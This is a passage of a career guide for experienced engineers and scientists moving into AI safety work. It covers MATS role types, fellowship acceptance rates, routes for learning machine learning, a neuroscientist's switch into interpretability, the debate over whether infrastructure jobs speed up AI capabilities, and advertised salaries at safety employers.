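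MATS calls people in these jobs Amplifiers, because they help research teams grow. It distinguishes them from Iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda, and Connectors, who create new agendas. Iterators have historically been most in demand, but in a podcast from the same month, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said this was starting to change as organisations grew. Kidd knows the vacancies first-hand, though he also has to fill some of them. 80,000 Hours says other leaders in the field have told it much the same.

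In *About my Job*, Cameron, the former finance product manager who joined MATS in 2025, describes a research manager's week. The manager meets each trainee for about half an hour to discuss progress, well-being and the next experiments, then spends roughly another hour per trainee commenting on drafts, preparing them for meetings with their mentor or helping with job applications. The mentor gives most of the scientific guidance. Cameron could often help without understanding the project deeply, by asking about priorities and uncertainties. They found it harder to push back, and warn that a manager who offers much support and little criticism early on can leave a trainee running uninformative experiments. As a senior manager, Cameron spent less than half their time on this work and much of the rest on managing other managers, hiring and office matters. Anyone who wants the job in order to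 be near research should ask how the time is split.

For posts starting in January 2027, MATS asks *Research Manager* applicants for two to five years' experience in any mix of management, research, policy work and mentoring. Applicants must also know the basic ideas behind catastrophic AI risk. MATS specifically welcomes engineering product managers. For the *Senior Research Manager* role, it asks for at least three years of management and two in a technical industry. Many engineering managers have that experience, but MATS rarely appoints newcomers directly to the senior grade.

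Engineering managers can stay closer to the code. MATS wants some of its research managers to build internal tools and help fellows become better engineers. Another option is the technical leadership post at the non-profit institute from the worked example. Neither job makes someone a researcher. Some MATS managers have co-authored papers they supported, but Cameron's next job, at the AI Security Institute, was research management again.

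### The objection that infrastructure work also advances AI capabilities

An engineer who makes a frontier laboratory's computers more efficient may speed up the training of more powerful models along with the safety experiments. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) presents the objection that these companies are trying to build very powerful general AI, which would pose very substantial risks. On this view, most jobs there bring such systems closer, leaving everyone less time to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours thinks avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up AI is a reasonable rule, but sees exceptions. It expects that jobs in safety research, safety engineering and security will often reduce risk more than they increase it.

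Infrastructure jobs can fall on either side of this rule. In an August 2024 revision of the article, 80,000 Hours says that training larger models on more data probably speeds up progress most, and that work on finished models contributes less. By that reasoning, improving the main training run is the worst choice, keeping only the safety team's evaluations running is much better, and maintaining a shared cluster is somewhere in between.

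80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the common reply that somebody else would take the job anyway, because an employer that makes you an offer probably expects you to do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. One of the eleven experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gave another reply. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase that number by about a 6,000th, while the experience could make them much more useful to safety later. But that fraction is misleading for infrastructure work, because an engineer who triples the efficiency of a company's training runs contributes far more than the average conference author.

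Some defenders argue that delay has its own dangers, because if computing power keeps growing while research slows, progress could later come in a sudden rush and leave less time to adapt. Others argue that a responsible company should stay ahead of careless ones, though that only helps if a responsible company exists. The experts in *Anonymous advice* disagreed, and one thought the considerations on each side were about equally strong.

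Some critics tell engineers to refuse even safety jobs at frontier laboratories, because the companies use the results to build better products. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field of AI, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to the president of Anthropic, one of these companies.

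A safety job can also change after the engineer takes it. Several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team left in spring 2024, reportedly because the team had not received the computing power the company had publicly promised, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other roles, and advises employees to keep enough savings to leave. Before accepting an infrastructure post, an engineer should ask which teams will use the system and who can reassign them. Someone who finds the objection persuasive can still do every kind of work described above at a government institute, a non-profit or a smaller company.

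The table matches these roles to common backgrounds. The matches are approximate, because they rest on a few guides and vacancies.

| Prior experience | Closest role | What to learn first | Possible step towards research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend or infrastructure | Scaling experiments | How training and evaluation runs work | Run experiments in a small research group |
| Developer tools or open source | Tools for researchers | How researchers use Inspect or TransformerLens | Replicate a paper with the tool |
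| Testing, data or reliability engineering | Running evaluations | Scoring methods and basic statistics | Vary a published evaluation and post the result |
| Information security | Protecting models and research platforms | How models work and how people attack them | AI control, or tests of models' hacking skills |
| General software, with an interest in security | Platform security on an established team | Cloud security and threat modelling | Security tests of AI systems |
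| Front-end or full-stack | Monitoring products or evaluation workbenches | Python, if missing | Build tools inside a research team |
| Product or project management | Research management | Main arguments about AI risk; how research projects run | Help to plan and write up papers |
| Engineering management | Research management or technical leadership | The same, plus enough machine learning to question a plan | Lead the engineering on a research project |

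## Working out what an experienced scientist brings and lacks

A physicist or biologist with fifteen years of research experience has already practised the part of the job that takes engineers longest to learn. They have chosen questions, designed experiments and learned from experience that some of their questions were bad. Many have never worked on a codebase that dozens of other people change every week. None of the main guides is written for scientists, so they can often learn more from articles about a single discipline and from programmes that recruit across the sciences.

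### Why the gap differs from an engineer's

Gleave thinks strong software engineers can typically learn to implement machine learning, although the style of work takes time to get used to. Research direction and theory take much longer, and people learn them by working with experienced researchers in a doctorate or an industrial laboratory. He adds that anyone who has done research in another science will find these skills easier to learn. A scientist therefore has a head start on the skills that take longest to learn, which an engineer lacks, and mostly needs programming practice.

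In the first months, a scientist who can design an experiment but can't get a model to train is often worse off than an engineer who can't yet design one. The engineer can still speed up someone else's experiment, while the scientist has no results to interpret. Over ten years, the scientist may be in the better position.

Suppose a team reports that a new training method cuts a model's harmful answers from 6% to 4%. A biologist who has watched many small effects vanish will ask how many times the team repeated the training, because two runs with different random starting values might differ by that much. She will want a control, such as a model that had the same amount of extra training on unrelated text. She can write up the result, even a null one, and teach a student to do the same. But if she repeats the training herself and the model produces gibberish, she could spend a week finding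 out why. Each adjustment to the model might have been too large, or her code might have scrambled the text. An engineer who has trained fifty models would have a good guess within minutes.

A scientist's skills in statistics, experimental controls, writing and supervision carry over to alignment work. Skill at choosing research questions carries over less well, because it depends on knowing what other people have tried and which answers would matter. Scientists' programs often have one author and one user, so writing them is poor preparation for working at a frontier laboratory. MATS warned in 2024 that even many professional developers risk being overwhelmed by code bases as large as those laboratories use.

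The pace is also different. According to the physicist who wrote *Physics to AI*, physics trains people to spend a year on one publishable result, whereas industry expects ten small improvements a year, none publishable alone. "Industry" here means companies that ship products, and the contrast is probably weaker in safety research, where papers still count. But *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), by a physicist who had just left Anthropic after a year working on its models, also describes AI as moving "insanely fast" compared with physics.

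### Advice by discipline

PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields, invites the widest range of applicants. It looks for people at doctoral or postdoctoral level, or with comparable research experience. Its list of relevant subjects includes mathematics, physics, neuroscience, ecology, evolutionary biology, linguistics, and political and economic theory. Applicants don't need a project in mind, because the staff help them develop one and find a mentor.

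Some organizations have paid particular attention to physicists. Open Philanthropy once discussed with a professor at Johns Hopkins University whether to approach physicists early or late in their careers, and whether a conference or research grants would attract them. Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge* offered them a weekend of research with mentors who knew both physics and AI safety.

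Physicists get conflicting advice about what to offer. *Physics to AI* recommends that they stop advertising their expertise in renormalization-group flows, a way of relating how a system behaves at different scales, and instead advertise that they can absorb a new mathematical subject in three months and be productive in six. Yet PrincInt, the organisation behind PIBBSS, has advertised two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto and listed renormalization-group approaches to neural networks among the topics. Commercial employers want the general ability, while those hiring for a few theoretical posts want the specialism, so a physicist applying to both needs two CVs.

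People in the field disagree about how much physicists can contribute. Supporters argue that someone who knows a lot of applied mathematics is more likely to notice when an alignment problem resembles one that physics has already solved. Critics reply that newcomers pick whatever problems fit their old tools, whether or not those problems are important. A physicist can guard against this by explaining to an alignment researcher what anyone would do differently if they knew the answer, before starting the calculation.

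Mathematicians usually pick up machine learning without much trouble, while people without a mathematical background often struggle with linear algebra. Theoretical researchers tend to think that alignment work seldom needs the deepest parts of graduate mathematics. Iliad, when announcing maths-heavy programmes for 2026, told a reader that a physics degree and some proof-based courses were enough. Finding a job is harder, because theoretical posts are scarce.

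*Brain enthusiasts in AI safety* is a guide for neuroscientists by Sam and Jan, who come from neuroscience and cognitive science. They ranked researchers by number of posts on the Alignment Forum, looked up each one's latest degree, and found that almost everyone came from computer science, physics or mathematics. This may be because the problem demands such training, or because the first people in the field had it. Sam and Jan therefore give two sets of advice. On their pessimistic view, the work is mostly theoretical, and a neuroscientist has to learn to code well and pick up some maths, like everyone else. On their optimistic view, the field needs more observation and experiment, so basic coding and the technical vocabulary are enough to start with.

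The guide dates from the time of GPT-3, and alignment research has since become more experimental, as optimists hoped. Programming is still necessary, because so many of the experiments take place inside models. Sam and Jan's best suggestion is interpretability, where they expect some methods for analysing brain recordings to work on artificial networks with little change. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research agenda from ten institutions, also recommends neuroscience methods for interpretability, along with less tested ideas such as fine-tuning AI systems on brain data. The *AI safety researcher career review* says that people with a background in neuroscience, especially computational neuroscience, may not have to go back to study.

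AI companies also recruit neuroscientists for work outside alignment. Rachyl Jones's *Now hiring* (2025) follows one who left New York University for Meta to work on the networks that recommend content on social media. A neuroscientist should therefore check what the team does before treating such an offer as a way into alignment.

The nearest openings for biologists are in preventing misuse, which is part of AI safety but not alignment. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a California Institute of Technology project to detect dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones. Sydney AI Safety expects its fellows to know the field's core concepts, but is more flexible with people who have deep knowledge of a biological, cyber or social-influence threat. A biologist who wants to study how models pursue goals will find fewer openings like these and will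 need much the same machine learning knowledge as a neuroscientist.

A footnote in *Brain enthusiasts in AI safety* directs social scientists to debate, a proposed alignment method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Whether debate works depends partly on how people judge arguments, which psychologists know how to test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has invited work on how advanced AI may change social, economic and legal systems. It prefers projects that can produce something within three to six months, which is short for researchers used to fieldwork.

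### Where MATS's three types put a senior scientist

MATS based its three types (Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers) on 31 interviews, each 30 minutes to two hours long, in the winter and spring of 2024. It was investigating a common claim that AI safety was short of research leaders most of all. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists and policy experts. MATS promised them anonymity and published what its team regarded as the consensus. The team didn't test anyone or sort careers statistically, and it says few people are purely one type. The scheme is most useful for predicting how an employer will read a scientist's CV.

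Someone who has run a laboratory may well identify with the Connectors, who create new research agendas. Connectors are the hardest type to bring in from another field. MATS thinks organisations can almost never hire one from outside, because people learn to reason about AI safety through long practice and argument with others who do it. Small groups usually form around a founder's ideas and have little use for someone else's. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is fair, and it suggests that a scientist with a strong agenda may have to start a group to pursue it.

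An experimental scientist has a better chance as an Iterator. Iterators have almost always proved themselves in another field first, though MATS estimates that an outsider may still need six months or more of retraining. MATS also looks for speed, so if two postdocs had spent equal time in academia, it would call the one with more papers or code contributions of the same quality the better Iterator. A scientist who has published one long study every three years will benefit from having some quick, small experiments to show as well.

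The Amplifier type may suit former laboratory heads best. They have supervised doctoral students, planned projects and dealt with quarrels, and organisations often hire Amplifiers who have had little contact with AI safety. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, has looked for research managers in both AI safety and biodefence, and a biologist could reasonably apply for the biodefence role. The difficulty is giving up control. Several employers told MATS that people with a strong research vision seemed unwilling to compromise, so they chose good collaborators over people with firm opinions about strategy.

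### How a neuroscientist made the switch

Adam Shai spent more than a decade in experimental neuroscience. As a postdoc he trained rats to perform tasks, recorded their neural activity and tried to work out how it led to intelligent behaviour. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that ChatGPT stunned him after its release in November 2022. He said that when he studied the transformer behind it, his intuitions about intelligence seemed completely wrong. Around the start of 2024 he gave up his plan to become a professor and began safety research full time, with support from PIBBSS. He later wished he had moved sooner.

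About ten years earlier, Shai had read about computational mechanics, a part of physics about which features of the past help predict the future. He had tried and failed several times to apply it to brain data. Then he met Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist who knew the subject well, and the two tried what Riechers calls "the smallest possible thing we could".

Shai and Riechers trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from a simple random process with hidden states that affect which symbol comes next. An ideal observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can't be certain of the current state, so they give each state a probability and revise the probabilities after every symbol. With three states, each set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points the observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats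 at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicted that the same pattern would appear in the transformer's activations, and they found it there. A neuroscientist can rarely check a prediction so exactly, because an experiment on a living brain records only a small part of its activity.

By September 2024 they had published the result, founded a research organisation called Simplex and run a hackathon in which eight teams worked on their open problems. The switch to full-time work had taken a little over a year from ChatGPT's release, and founding an organisation and publishing a result had taken less than nine months more. Simplex's funding proposal says people are its main bottleneck and asks for money to hire two research scientists and two research engineers for a year. The engineers would write software to generate training data, train networks on it and analyse them, so the founders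 planned to hire much of the engineering skill they needed. Raising the money was harder and slower than Shai had expected, but by August 2025 the Astera Institute was funding them, and Astera lists him as a co-lead of Simplex.

Other neuroscientists may not be able to copy this. Riechers had a master's degree in electrical and computer engineering as well as his doctorate, and MATS notes that he had spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. Simplex acknowledges that the theory applies most naturally to perfect prediction, which real models don't achieve, and that the method still has to work on the largest models.

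The physicist Steven Byrnes took a different route. According to The Org's *Steven Byrnes*, he worked at Draper, an engineering organisation, for more than five years, researched independently on grants from March 2021 to August 2022, and then became a research fellow at Astera. Neither he nor Shai seems to have started in a junior engineering post. But both succeeded, and a scientist who tried the same thing and ran out of money would be much harder to find.

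### Engineer, research lead or academic

A scientist who programs well can start as a junior research engineer and work towards choosing the research questions, which 80,000 Hours describes as one way to become a research lead. The non-profit institute from the payments engineer's example accepts academic publications as evidence of experience and encourages academics who have never worked as software engineers to apply. Its engineers may propose research directions, and their names go on the papers. Daily code review would also teach a scientist more about writing shared code than working alone would. However, the move means losing status, since a former professor may report to someone fifteen years younger. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* also tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting to get such a job.

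Leading research close to one's old discipline makes more use of what the scientist already knows. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably do more good, and calls a doctorate practically the default for people who want to lead research. It has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Most industrial groups Gleave had spoken to slightly preferred additional researchers to engineers, but would still rather hire a great research engineer than an average researcher. Newcomers, whatever their reputation in physics, are likely to be average at best at choosing alignment questions. Joining somebody else's agenda first reduces the risk of choosing badly. MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* describes the research stream the two men mentor, which welcomes people strong in mathematical modelling, machine-learning engineering or both.

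Bringing alignment questions into an existing academic post is the easiest choice to reverse, because the scientist keeps a salary, students and a field to return to. Funding is available through the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since announced its first 60 grants and grown to £27 million. Some academics may need to change less than they expect, because 80,000 Hours counts a lot of university research on interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) as relevant even when it isn't labelled as safety research.

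The drawback for academics is that they have less access to the most capable models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do the safety research themselves. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former DeepMind researcher recalls thinking that most of the safety work he wanted to do would fit better at one of these companies. He now calls this "a bad take", though he still thinks companies are the easiest place to do work that needs full access to the internals of frontier models. Academics should therefore look for questions that a small or openly available model can answer, as Shai and Riechers did.

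A scientist with a permanent post can try one such project with a student before giving anything up. A postdoc whose contract runs out next year is better off applying for engineering jobs and theoretical fellowships at the same time.

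## Deciding how much machine learning to learn, and by which route

Estimates of how much machine learning a switcher needs to study range from a few days to several months of full-time work. They differ mostly because they are for different jobs.

### Which job each estimate fits

In a comment under *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones estimated that after a few months' full-time study, a lack of machine-learning knowledge should no longer be the main thing keeping a developer from a job as a machine-learning engineer, provided they already know multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability. He expected developers without that maths to take longer, but wouldn't predict how long, because he thinks people differ more in how easily they learn maths than in how easily they learn machine learning.

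BlueDot Impact tells software engineers that they don't have to spend "100s of hours" learning machine learning. It suggests choosing one research area, paper or question and learning just enough to work on it. This advice suits people who will scale up experiments or build tools for researchers, so it doesn't conflict with Jones's estimate.

Employers sound more demanding. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical AI safety, and they still called for deeper technical training of the kind machine-learning bootcamps offer. They also wanted people who can navigate a large production code base and coordinate with other teams. An experienced engineer can usually do both already, so the bootcamp material is the larger gap. MATS summarized its impressions without giving counts, so it is unclear how many interviewees wanted more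 training.

Jobs outside technical research require much less machine learning. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people running organisations in the field. Several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach enough about AI to someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience, though they explicitly excluded technical research posts.

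Someone who wants to be a research engineer should therefore plan on Jones's figure of "a few months". If that means three months at 40 hours a week, it is about 480 hours, or 48 weeks of evenings at ten hours a week. Two months would take 32 weeks of evenings, and four would take 64. An engineer who only wants to run the cluster or improve the evaluation software can stop well before 200 hours, or 20 weeks. Hours are a poor measure for research leads, who also have to learn which questions are worth asking. The MATS interviewees found that ability the hardest to develop.

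### The six routes

The table compares the main ways of learning. The hours for replicating a paper and for contributing code are rough estimates for an experienced programmer.

| Route | Time | Money | Feedback | Evidence for an employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | 60 weeks for 480 hours, at eight hours a week | Salary continues | Colleagues and users | A working system, often confidential |
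| Evening study with ARENA | 16 to 20 weeks at ten hours a week | Little beyond computing costs | Published solutions, perhaps a study partner | Exercise code, which is weak evidence |
| Replicating a paper | 40 to 100 hours | Model queries or rented processors | The published result, then readers' comments | Code and a public write-up |
| Contributing to an open-source safety tool | 10 to 40 hours per contribution | Almost none | Maintainers' reviews | A public change to software that researchers use |
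| Fellowship | Ten weeks to five months full-time, often with an extension | Usually a stipend | A mentor and other fellows | A research project and a mentor's reference |
| Full-time sabbatical | About 12 weeks for 480 hours | No salary, though a grant may help | Only what the person arranges | Whatever they publish |

Learning at work is the safest route, and it goes best when the employer already has a model that needs work. The payments engineer could ask to help with her company's fraud model. She might first reproduce last month's training run, then change one input, compare the two versions on transactions not used to train either, and release the better one to a few customers. If a run fails, a colleague can explain the failure the same afternoon. But fraud models often use tables of numbers, so she may learn a lot about training and measurement but little about language models. She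 probably can't publish the work either, and Barnes's respondents strongly urged applicants to show their work in public.

ARENA, the curriculum for safety engineering, is also taught as a full-time course in London. ARENA describes it as a four-to-five-week bootcamp, or 160 to 200 hours at 40 hours a week, with an optional first week reviewing neural networks. Places are few, and according to ARENA, the course that ran from late May to late June 2026 had 26 in-person participants. They rated their enjoyment 8.8 out of 10 on average, but that doesn't measure whether the course helps engineers find jobs.

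People with full-time jobs can do the same exercises at home. *ARENA in 12 Weeks*, an unsigned adaptation for readers who write Python but have never studied machine learning, has them work in groups of two or three. They read an explanation during the week, then meet for three to four hours and work through a notebook on one shared screen, taking turns to type. The twelve meetings total only 36 to 48 hours, so a group that does little between them will cover a fraction of the full course. The main benefit of working in a group is probably that the other members notice when someone stops attending.

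Replicating a paper and then changing one thing teaches less machine learning but produces a result. Suppose a paper reports that a model refused 90% of 300 dangerous requests. An engineer would first run the original requests on the same model, and should get close to 90%. If she gets 60%, she has probably made a mistake in the settings and has to find it. Then she writes 300 new requests of the same kind. With 300 requests in each set, the standard error of the difference between the two refusal rates is about 2.4 percentage points, so a gap of less than about five points, such as a drop to 88%, may be chance. A drop to 75% would be worth writing up.

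The quickest way to get outside criticism is to contribute to a safety tool. The inspect-evals library contains ready-to-run tests for the Inspect framework, and its public issue list includes benchmarks that still need to be added. To add one, an engineer has to load the questions, write the scoring rule and check the scores against the original paper. She learns how evaluations work without training a model. That is enough for many jobs in tools and evaluation, but not for jobs that involve training models.

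A fellowship provides a mentor, which the cheaper routes lack, but it takes longer than it first appears. MATS's autumn 2026 programme runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, but Ryan Kidd said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows go on to an extension of six months or more. A mid-career fellow who arranges ten weeks' leave may therefore end up wanting nine months. OpenAI's new fellowship, for researchers, engineers and practitioners, lasts nearly five months, until February 2027.

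MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 replied. Asked what the programme had done for them, 32 credited it with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The alumni who replied were probably more successful than those who didn't, but their answers suggest that contacts and credentials matter nearly as much as what fellows learn.

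A sabbatical is the fastest way to do 480 hours, but it is also the easiest to waste. Kidd says that many people do "some moderate re-skilling" and then can't get hired. He explains that a fast-growing organisation soon runs short of managers, so it looks for recruits who are good enough to justify the extra supervision and could soon supervise others. Three months of courses won't show that someone meets that standard. Someone who takes the time off should spend at least half of it on an experiment they can write up for other people to read, and arrange in advance for a researcher to criticise it.

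### How hard it is to get a fellowship

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 review of posts and documents from roughly the previous three years, has the widest set of figures. Many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to its author's unpublished research, yet the author expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026. Pivotal gives similar acceptance rates of about 3% for its own fellowship and 1–5% for comparable programmes.

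These rates are per application, so they understate the chances of someone who applies to several programmes. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, filling 2,000 places would take more than 66,000 applications, so either many people apply several times or some large programmes are much less selective. Five independent applications with a 3% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one offer. In practice the chance is lower, because the same weakness can lead to all five being rejected.

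MATS publishes the most detail. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, or 5.7%. Of those who chose the track for experiments on models, 6.4% got an offer. The rate was lowest for the compute infrastructure track, the obvious choice for a backend engineer. Six of the 277 people who chose it got an offer, about 2%. Applicants could choose several tracks and six is a small number, but the obvious track may not be the easiest to get into.

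MATS also published the formula it used to shortlist people for the experimental track. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The 35% for technical execution was split into 17.5% for machine-learning engineering, 10.5% for software engineering and 7% for maths. An engineer who raised her machine-learning score from 20 to 70 out of 100 by studying would gain just under nine points overall. Raising her research score by the same amount, with a project directly relevant to the mentors she applied to, would gain her 25. After a few months of study, a small experiment of her own would probably help her application more than another course.

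The formula was harsher for scientists. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an area adjacent to the mentors' work and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. For an ecologist with a research score of 90 and no relevant project, that score would fall to 54 and the total score would fall by 18 points. One relevant replication might move some of that experience into a better category. Mentors made the final choice, and MATS may change the weights.

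Rejection is weaker evidence of low ability than it feels. In an analysis of its own selection, MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Only admitted applicants were rated, so the test may be more useful than this suggests, but MATS still concludes that selection from applications is fundamentally noisy. Reapplying is also common. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, who had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, perhaps because people who had nearly got in were the most likely to reapply.

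Applying also takes study time. One unsuccessful applicant, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), recorded spending 22 hours on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on questions from individual mentors, two on the coding test and three on a work test. For somebody who studies ten hours a week, that is more than two weeks of study. Pivotal has shortened its form and expects most people to need less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

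### What happens to fellows afterwards

The best-known placement figure is that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety. Kidd applied it to all 446 past fellows and spoke of permanent jobs, but he included independent researchers who live on grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* applies the figure only to people who took part before 2025. It also warns that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than other fellowships do, especially short or remote ones.

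An earlier report, published by MATS in December 2024, is less encouraging. It covers 36 scholars who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had not found a job. A third were doing independent research, and 6% worked at a technical safety organisation. Some of them must have found jobs later, so this doesn't refute the 80%, but the first five months also matter to someone with a mortgage.

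Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also arrives at roughly 80%, based on 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships. Clay judged by eye who worked in AI safety. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who had left the field might not mention it. He calls the result directional. He also found that 11% took another fellowship afterwards, so the first one doesn't always lead to a job.

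At the frontier companies, a fellowship can work as a long job interview. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's programme details, says that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time. Kidd believes the programme accepts about 2% of applicants. These figures don't show how much the fellowships helped, because people who can beat thirty or forty other applicants might have found a job anyway.

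### How old the successful applicants are

None of these placement rates is broken down by age or previous career. Kidd said on the podcast that the median MATS fellow is 27, and he thought the oldest in the latest cohort was between 55 and 60. He also said that about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet and about 15% already have a doctorate. Someone who graduated at 22 and went straight to work would have five years' experience at 27, so only a minority of fellows can have had a long career.

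That doesn't prove MATS prefers young people. Older professionals may apply less often because they can't leave a job or a family for three months. To separate the two explanations, MATS would have to publish acceptance rates by age or years of work. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers education and current enrolment but not age or work experience. The share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then apparently dropped to 8% in summer 2026. The education shares for that last cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may reflect missing answers.

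An experienced applicant should ask a programme how many of its recent fellows had ten years of work experience and what those fellows do now. MATS says it welcomes applicants at a range of career stages. In January 2026 it was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which would suit a former laboratory head better than a ten-week programme.

### The argument that a week and a weekend could be enough

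*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post from August 2026, argues that fellowships fail mid-career people because they are designed for entry-level talent. It calls it unreasonable to ask an established professional to quit, take a large pay cut and spend three months on something with no guaranteed job at the end. The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* support this argument, since 13 experienced people called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

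According to the post, experienced people already have the valuable skills and only need to learn about AI safety, which they could do reasonably well with "maybe a week's worth of reading and a weekend-long workshop", or about 56 hours in total. Organisers would look for people with a strong public record and invite them directly. The model is Praxis, whose organisers used tournament results to pick the best competitive debaters of the past decade, gave them some reading and two days of talks, and then helped those interested apply for jobs. Under the proposal, people who decided to switch would get a transition grant, and later a co-founder or advisers who know the field.

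One sceptical commenter thought it depended on the role. Someone in operations might start with the basics and learn the rest at work, but most people need help beyond a weekend to learn another way of seeing the world. The commenter also defended some of the obstacles because they select for commitment, but conceded that family duties stop some fully committed people. Organisers would struggle to tell beforehand which guests shared the field's aims, and brilliant debaters might persuade everyone of the wrong strategy.

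The proposal looks reasonable for the jobs its author emphasises, which are communications, operations and management, but even there it has limits. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that programme managers need to know it well, and people who build up the field need tacit knowledge that reading groups can't teach. Fifty-six hours is far too little for technical research. MATS's interviewees complained that even three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently. But a weekend is a quick way for an engineer to find out whether she wants to spend the other 424 hours.

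### A year of evenings for the payments engineer

She has ten hours a week, and hasn't decided between infrastructure work and a research engineering job. She can put off that choice for ten weeks, because both need the same start:

1. Weeks 1 to 4: read about AI risk, revise linear algebra, and complete BlueDot's short first project.
2. Weeks 5 to 10: add a benchmark to inspect-evals and respond to the maintainers' criticism.
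3. Week 10: decide. If she enjoyed the software more than the results, she applies for infrastructure and tools jobs now and learns any further machine learning as the work requires it.
4. Weeks 11 to 30: otherwise, work through ARENA with a partner, and drop optional sections if she falls behind.
5. Weeks 31 to 42: replicate a paper, change one variable and publish the result, even if nothing changed.
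6. Weeks 43 to 48: follow up the most useful criticism with a second, smaller experiment, and apply to jobs and one or two fellowships.

The plan uses all 480 hours and leaves no room for illness or a bad month at work, so she should expect it to take more than a year. If she has forgotten most of her calculus and probability as well, Jones's estimate no longer applies to her, and nobody knows how much longer she will need. A biologist could follow the same plan but should start the replication earlier and spend more of the time on shared code.

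## Counting the cost in pay, savings and location

The payments engineer can study in the evenings as planned without losing any salary. If she quits to study, or later takes a job that pays less, she needs to know how much the switch is likely to cost and how much of that she could lose even if it fails. The cost depends a lot on the employer, because safety organisations advertise very different pay for similar work.

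### What employers pay

In 2022, 80,000 Hours called it a myth that effective organisations pay far less than top companies, and wrote that many non-profits, including some in AI safety, offer salaries and benefits that compete with for-profit firms. BlueDot came to nearly the opposite view in 2026, after speaking to more than ten hiring managers. It described their organisations as small, with fewer than 50 staff, and said their salaries "can't compete with big tech companies".

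Job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 show how far each statement is true. Two of OpenAI's are open to newcomers. *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is for someone with at least five years' engineering experience and an interest in machine learning, and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* requires no earlier work on safety. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) is for people with some AI research experience. Its *Software Engineer, Safeguards* job involves monitoring models and preventing misuse.

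Among the non-profits, METR has a research post, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and a security post, *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. The 80,000 Hours job board lists vacancies at Redwood Research. The non-profit institute from the engineer's worked example has advertised for senior research engineers and a *Research Lead*.

| Employer | Job | Advertised yearly pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
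| OpenAI | Safety software engineer | $185,000–$385,000 | Extra |
| OpenAI | Agent safety researcher | $380,000–$500,000 | Extra |
| Anthropic | Safeguards software engineer | $320,000–$485,000 | Extra |
| Anthropic | Alignment research engineer or scientist | $350,000–$500,000 | Extra |
| METR | Research staff | $250,000–$450,000 | None |
| METR | Security platform engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | None |
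| Redwood Research | Empirical researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | None |
| Non-profit institute | Senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | None |
| Non-profit institute | Research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | None |
| Large technology companies, 2022 | Senior software engineer | About $300,000–$400,000 | Included |

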